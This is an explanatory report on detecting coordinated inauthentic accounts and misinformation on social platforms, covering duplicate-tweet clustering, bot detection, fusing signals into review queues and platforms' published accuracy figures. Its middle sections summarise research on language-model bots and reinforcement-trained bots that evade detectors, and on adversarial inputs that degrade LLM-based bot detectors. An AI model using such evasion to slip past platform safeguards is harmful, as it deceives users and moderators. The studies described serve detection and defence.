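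Shafin and Carbunar turned each tweet into a descriptor of 384 numbers and grouped tweets whose descriptors were closer than a set distance. They chose the distance by trying several on 7,053 tweets whose correct groups they already knew, and the best setting put all but nine of these in the right group. In the full collection, the method found 514,958 duplicate tweets from 4,938 accounts, about a tenth of all the tweets. These duplicates fell into 172,589 groups, averaging three tweets each. All 200 groups that Shafin and Carbunar checked by hand consisted of real duplicates.

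They then linked accounts that had at least ten duplicated tweets in common, which left 1,366 accounts. A standard algorithm sorted these into 62 communities, whose members had many links to each other and few to other communities. Nine communities held 85.6% of the accounts. Six consisted largely of accounts affiliated with the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party, and two consisted largely of accounts affiliated with the opposition Indian National Congress. No community mixed the two parties.

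The study showed that these accounts repeatedly posted nearly identical text along party lines. It did not show that the accounts were fake or that anyone controlled them jointly, although the paper calls the behaviour "inauthentic". Party volunteers who paste messages from a group chat would produce the same pattern as a paid operation. The study also grouped accounts without a time window, so tweets posted months apart could link two accounts. A common method that compares each tweet only with the next ten in the timeline found just 42,820 duplicates. Shafin and Carbunar treat their larger count as a sign of greater sensitivity to coordination, but copies posted far apart are weaker evidence of it.

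The study also didn't establish how many of the 514,958 tweets were false. Shafin and Carbunar fact-checked 200 groups and found that 53 contained misinformation AltNews had not reported. But they had picked long-running groups that contained contentious keywords, such as "boycott", so the share would probably be lower among duplicates in general.

The low share of bots was estimated with Botometer, but it is probably roughly right. If Botometer found only a fifth of the bots here, as an older version did in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, bots would still make up only about 4% of the accounts.

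### Fans, activists and emergencies

A co-posting network can show that accounts act together, but not that they pretend to be independent. Many honest groups would trigger the same detector. Fans agree to post a hashtag at the hour a record comes out, and campaigners give supporters a text to copy, so their posts match word for word. If the dam really burst, hundreds of residents would share the official warning within a minute. *Setting the clock* notes that coordinated behaviour is not inherently malicious or inauthentic.

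The method could even flag honest groups more often than dishonest ones, because honest groups have no reason to vary their wording or timing to avoid detection. Nobody has published a false positive rate for fans or activists on a live platform, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Additional evidence can separate some of these cases. In the five-account example, a platform could check whether A, B and C used the same device or registered from the same address on the same day, as Deep Entity Classification does. Three friends with notifications switched on would probably have separate phones and years of unrelated posts. But a family can share a device, and a disciplined operation can give every worker a phone, so this evidence isn't conclusive either. Outsiders usually can't see device or registration data, so researchers working from public posts should be cautious about calling a cluster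 inauthentic.

The harm from a false detection also depends on how the platform responds. Removing the accounts of a cluster of activists would silence legitimate speech, while sending the cluster's most-shared post to a fact-checker would do little harm.

### Accounts run by language models

Botometer's training data come from a time when most bots wrote badly or repeated themselves. Language models can write fluent posts that differ across accounts, which makes text a weaker clue. Detectors that examine connections between accounts could still catch earlier simulated networks of language-model bots, because many of those bots had few or no links to others. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Individual Mimicry*, 2026) simulated 1,000 bots with more lifelike connections and mixed them with 1,000 human accounts. Text-based and connection-based detectors both became substantially worse at telling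 the two apart.

This was a simulation, and the detectors relied on the accounts' text and connections. A platform would also have device and registration records, which better writing doesn't change. How far accuracy has fallen on a real platform is unknown, because outsiders can't tell which accounts language models run and the platforms haven't published a figure.

Language models can also help detect automated accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, reports that adding them to detectors raised F1 by up to nine percentage points on TwiBot-22, a public dataset of Twitter accounts. Those accounts date from 2022 or earlier, so the gain shows little about how well the detectors would recognise accounts run by today's models. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein (2026) reduced the accuracy of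 such detectors by up to 48% with deliberately altered inputs, but kept it at 86% under strong attacks by combining several models.

Reports from users are another signal. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 recruits and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding an automatic detector, and didn't use language models to decide what to do. Each day the recruits listed the accounts they suspected were bots.

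Individual people were poor at this. Men and women both had an F1 score of about 0.45, and only 86 of the recruits took an active part. Some of the other comparisons are hard to believe. For instance, the 72 participants with a master's degree or higher scored 0.07, which doesn't fit with averages of 0.45 for both sexes. The main finding, that combining people's reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone, is more plausible.

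## Combining the signals into one decision

A platform often has several weak clues about a post and no decisive one. Suppose a new post shows a picture of the burst dam that only loosely resembles one in a matching bank. The picture has an AI watermark, and the account belongs to a cluster of accounts that post in step. None of these clues is enough on its own to call the post false, so the platform needs a way to weigh them together.

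### Rules, scores and queues

The simplest method is a list of rules that software applies in order, from the most certain evidence to the least. For the dam post, the list might look like this:

1. If the picture closely matches a banked one, take the action attached to that entry.
2. If it matches loosely, or the text seems to repeat a debunked claim, send the post to a reviewer.
3. If it has a valid AI record or watermark, add an AI label.
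4. If the account belongs to a suspicious cluster, move the post up the review queue or show it to fewer people in the meantime.

A close copy match can trigger action on its own because a person has already judged the content. Account signals can justify removing a fake account, but they don't show that its posts were false.

Rules that set a threshold for each signal are easy to explain to someone who appeals, but they don't add up weak evidence, so a post that falls just short of every threshold gets no action. A model that takes all the scores as inputs can add them up, but its decisions are harder to explain, and it may work badly once new posts stop resembling its training data.

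Both methods leave a middle group of posts for people to judge, and there are far more of these than reviewers can read. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) summarises Meta's published design for ordering them. Each post joins a queue for reviewers with a particular skill, such as a language. Within the queue, posts rank by a value based on predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes. The next available reviewer gets the top post and can remove it, keep it, return it to the queue or send it to another queue.

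The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers. Each post's value is the chance that it is misleading, multiplied by its predicted views and divided by its review time. All three posts are assumed to be equally harmful.

| Post | Chance it is misleading | Predicted views | Review time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely matched picture from a coordinated cluster | 20% | 50,000 | 2 min | 5,000 |
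| Reworded rumour that is spreading fast | 5% | 300,000 | 5 min | 3,000 |
| Near-certain repeat from a small account | 80% | 2,000 | 1 min | 1,600 |

The post most likely to be misleading comes last because few people will see it. If the first post's chance of being misleading were only 2% without the clue from the cluster, its value would be 500 and it would drop to the bottom.

This kind of ranking works only if the scores are comparable. One classifier's 0.8 may correspond to a 60% chance of a violation and another's to 10%, so *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) argues that platforms must calibrate the scores before merging them. Reviewers' decisions can supply the data for this, but if reviewers see only high-scoring posts, the platform can't learn how many low-scoring ones were misleading. One remedy is to send reviewers mostly the top posts and occasionally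 a random one. Meta's system also updates its combined score as reviewers' decisions come in, which helps it adapt to new trends.

Platforms can also simulate changes to a queue before making them. In *QUEST*, Makhijani and colleagues (2021) used a simulator to plan how many reviewers a system needs and how to order their work. They note that waiting for the reviewer with the best record on a type of content may improve the decision but keeps the post up for longer, a trade-off the table leaves out.

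### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a standard way to combine clues. It works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If $M$ means that the post is misleading and $S$ is a signal, then

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(\text{not } M \mid S)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the signal is among misleading posts than among others. If several signals are independent within each group, multiplying their ratios gives the combined ratio.

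Suppose one post in 1,000 is misleading, so the odds start at 1 to 999. The table adds the dam post's three signals one at a time. All the shares are invented.

| Signal | Share of misleading posts with it | Share of other posts with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance the post is misleading so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.1% |
| Weak picture match | 40% | 1% | 40 | 3.8% |
| AI mark | 15% | 5% | 3 | 10.7% |
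| Coordinated cluster | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 70.6% |

The ratios multiply to 2,400, which raises the odds that the post is misleading from 1:999 to about 2.4:1. Together, the three clues make the post more likely misleading than not, though each alone would leave the chance below 4%.

### How far the first answer was too confident

The 70.6% figure depends on the signals being independent, and here they probably aren't. Suppose a campaign for dam safety makes an AI illustration of a breach, captions it honestly and asks its supporters to post it at noon. Each post has an AI mark, comes from a cluster and may loosely match the banked picture. All three signals then have the same innocent cause, and multiplying them counts that cause three times.

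The next table covers a million posts, of which 1,000 are misleading. Each signal is as common overall as before, but in the correlated case, 30% of the posts with a weak match also have an AI mark, whether or not they are misleading. Of the posts with both signals, 25% of the misleading ones and 10% of the others belong to a cluster.

| Posts that have | Independent: misleading | Independent: other | Correlated: misleading | Correlated: other |
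|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak match | 400 | 9,990 | 400 | 9,990 |
| A weak match and an AI mark | 60 | 500 | 120 | 2,997 |
| All three signals | 6 | 2.5 | 30 | 300 |
| Chance that a post with all three is misleading | 70.6% | | 9.1% | |

The correct probability in the correlated case is 9.1%, so the first calculation overstated the odds by a factor of 24. A platform that relied on that calculation and labelled all these posts automatically would expect about seven in ten labels to be right, but only one in eleven would be.

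The AI mark gives no further evidence once the platform knows about the match, because it is equally common in both groups. The cluster's likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2.5. To find these lower figures, a platform has to measure how often the signals occur together in posts that people have judged, which takes a lot of reviewing because only 330 posts in a million have all three.

### An AI mark can point either way

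The example used a ratio of 3 for the AI mark regardless of the post's content. But the mark is evidence of where the picture came from, and what that implies about whether the post is false depends on the caption. These shares are also invented.

| What the post says about the picture | Misleading posts with an AI mark | Other posts with an AI mark | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Photo of the dam last night" | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
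| "What a breach could look like" | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| "This viral dam photo is AI-made" | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

In the last row, the post claims that a photograph is fake. The claim is misleading if the photograph is real, so finding an AI mark makes the post more likely to be true. A fusion model that added a fixed amount of suspicion for every AI mark would penalise people for debunking fakes.

A platform can avoid the problem by using the mark only to label the content's origin. TikTok bases its AI label on marks, uploaders' declarations and its own detection models. In November 2025 TikTok said it had begun telling viewers whether a label came from its AI detection, the creator or a TikTok tool.

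### What Facebook gained from fusion in 2020

Facebook's *TIES* tests a model that combines two scores, one from a post's content and one from how people react to it. The reaction model takes a sequence of up to 512 interactions of eight types, such as "anger" reactions, comments and shares. It also uses a descriptor of each person who interacted, which another system computed from their connections on Facebook. A share by someone who often spreads misinformation can therefore count differently from one by someone who doesn't.

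The researchers trained the reaction model and a separate model for the post's pictures and words. They then combined the two scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ with logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$$

Here $p$ is the estimated chance that the post is misinformation. Adding terms on the left-hand scale multiplies the odds, as in the dam example. But here training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from labelled posts, so overlapping signals tend to get smaller weights. This corrects some of the double counting, though a formula this simple can't represent a signal whose meaning changes with the caption.

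They used the same approach for fake accounts. The existing model classified accounts using more than 1,000 hand-designed features, and the new one used sequences of 44 kinds of action, such as following a page. The table shows the change in the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Task | New model alone, compared with the existing one | Both combined, compared with the existing one |
|---|---|---|
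| Misinformation, 130,000 posts | −0.099 | +0.047 |
| Fake accounts, 2.5 million accounts | −0.052 | +0.011 |

In both tasks, the interactions were less predictive than the existing model, but they added information it lacked. The gain for fake accounts was small, probably because the model's 1,000 features already covered much of the same activity. Both gains held up when the researchers repeated the experiment on different splits of the data.

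Those splits all came from one dataset, so the test posts could concern the same events as the training posts. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain would hold for a new rumour or for data from a later month. It may not, since many bot detectors that scored well on familiar datasets did little better than guessing on new ones. However, patterns of reaction may carry over to new topics better than words do. Precision would also be lower on the live platform, because misinformation makes up a far smaller share of posts there than the roughly 10% in the dataset.

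The reaction model also can't help at upload, when a label would do the most good, because a post has no reactions until people have seen it.

TikTok's copy detector and the 2026 experiment that pooled people's reports with AI bot detectors combine other sets of signals, but neither combines content, account and spread signals into a single misinformation score.

### What the platforms say about combining signals

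Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists three main technologies. Rate limits restrict how fast an account can act, matching finds copies of content that Meta has already judged, and AI looks for violations that Meta has not seen before. Meta typically removes a match automatically, while AI can remove a post, reduce its reach, leave it alone or send it for review. Meta ranks posts for review by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation.

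Before Meta launches a new tool, it runs the tool on current posts and only records what it would have done. Reviewers then check those decisions. This tests the tool on newer data than it was trained on, which *TIES* did not do, but Meta hasn't published the results. Meta has also said it will move to more advanced language models over the next few years. It reported that in one test these models did better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting impersonations of celebrities.

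TikTok checks each upload before it appears, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). Software removes a video automatically only when confidence is very high, mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity. Specialist moderators handle misinformation. They assess claims that AI extracts from a video and can consult a store of earlier fact-checks. Videos with many views may get another check. The system applies strict rules first, then ranks videos in a queue. The report describes similarity detection, account activity and Content Credentials as separate tools.

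X uses machine learning together with heuristics, simple patterns of words or behaviour that it can deploy quickly when a new kind of violation appears. Reviewers check some flagged posts, and software acts on others without review if the model has been accurate in the past. YouTube's report under the EU disinformation code is less detailed, but says that machine learning finds content similar to what YouTube has already removed, while separate teams follow new trends and malicious actors.

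These public descriptions contain no evidence that any of the four platforms combines provenance marks and account signals into one judgement about whether a post is misleading, though they may do so privately. Meta has told the Oversight Board that its systems depend on each other, but not how their scores combine.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The first reports to use a common template came out in early 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the accuracy figures, where accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone.

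The three measures together also reveal something the platforms didn't state. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, and all three come from the same set of items, the share of those items that broke the rules must be

$$b = \frac{1-A}{1 - 2R + R/P}$$

The last column gives that share.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
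| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The platforms therefore seem to have measured different things. Facebook's set looks like a sample of ordinary posts, while nearly everything in TikTok's set broke the rules, perhaps because someone or something had already flagged it. TikTok's 93.8% recall would then not show how many unflagged violations it misses. Facebook's 52% looks much worse but may be more realistic. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items, because 94% precision and 95% recall would put accuracy above the reported 84%.

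YouTube's recall figure would mean that its software caught about one violation in 670. That is more likely to reflect an odd definition or an error than YouTube's real performance, and YouTube supplied ranges instead of single averages. The row does show that accuracy means little when violations are rare, because software that flagged nothing would also have scored 98.9%.

Definitions also seem to have changed over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The new template's figure is 91.8%. If the method had stayed the same, errors would have risen tenfold in six months, so a change of method is a much more likely explanation.

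Meta's older measure was the "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic removals that Meta later reversed. In the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For Facebook posts alone, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rates for all 24 languages were above the combined figure, probably because that figure also counts items that have no language, such as accounts.

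An overturn rate misses mistakes that nobody challenges, and Meta calls it only an approximate guide. X's earlier reports likewise used appeals and successful appeals to represent its error rate. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the act, but appealed decisions are not typical of all decisions.

Meta has since published a more useful measure, the share of all its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, this was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that the rate held steady in the following quarter, except very briefly, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

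None of these figures is specific to misinformation. Spam made up 46% of the posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, so an overall score mostly reflects easier problems. The overturn rate also leaves out reductions in reach, the usual penalty after a fact-check. Facebook made almost 9 million such reductions in the same period, 78% automatically. People complained about 207,579 and Facebook reversed 9,303, or about one in 970 of all reductions. The true error rate is at least that high, since few people appeal.

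The EU's public database of individual moderation decisions can't fill the gap. Each entry records whether software detected the item and whether software made the decision. But Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, even though it usually acted on the day the content appeared.
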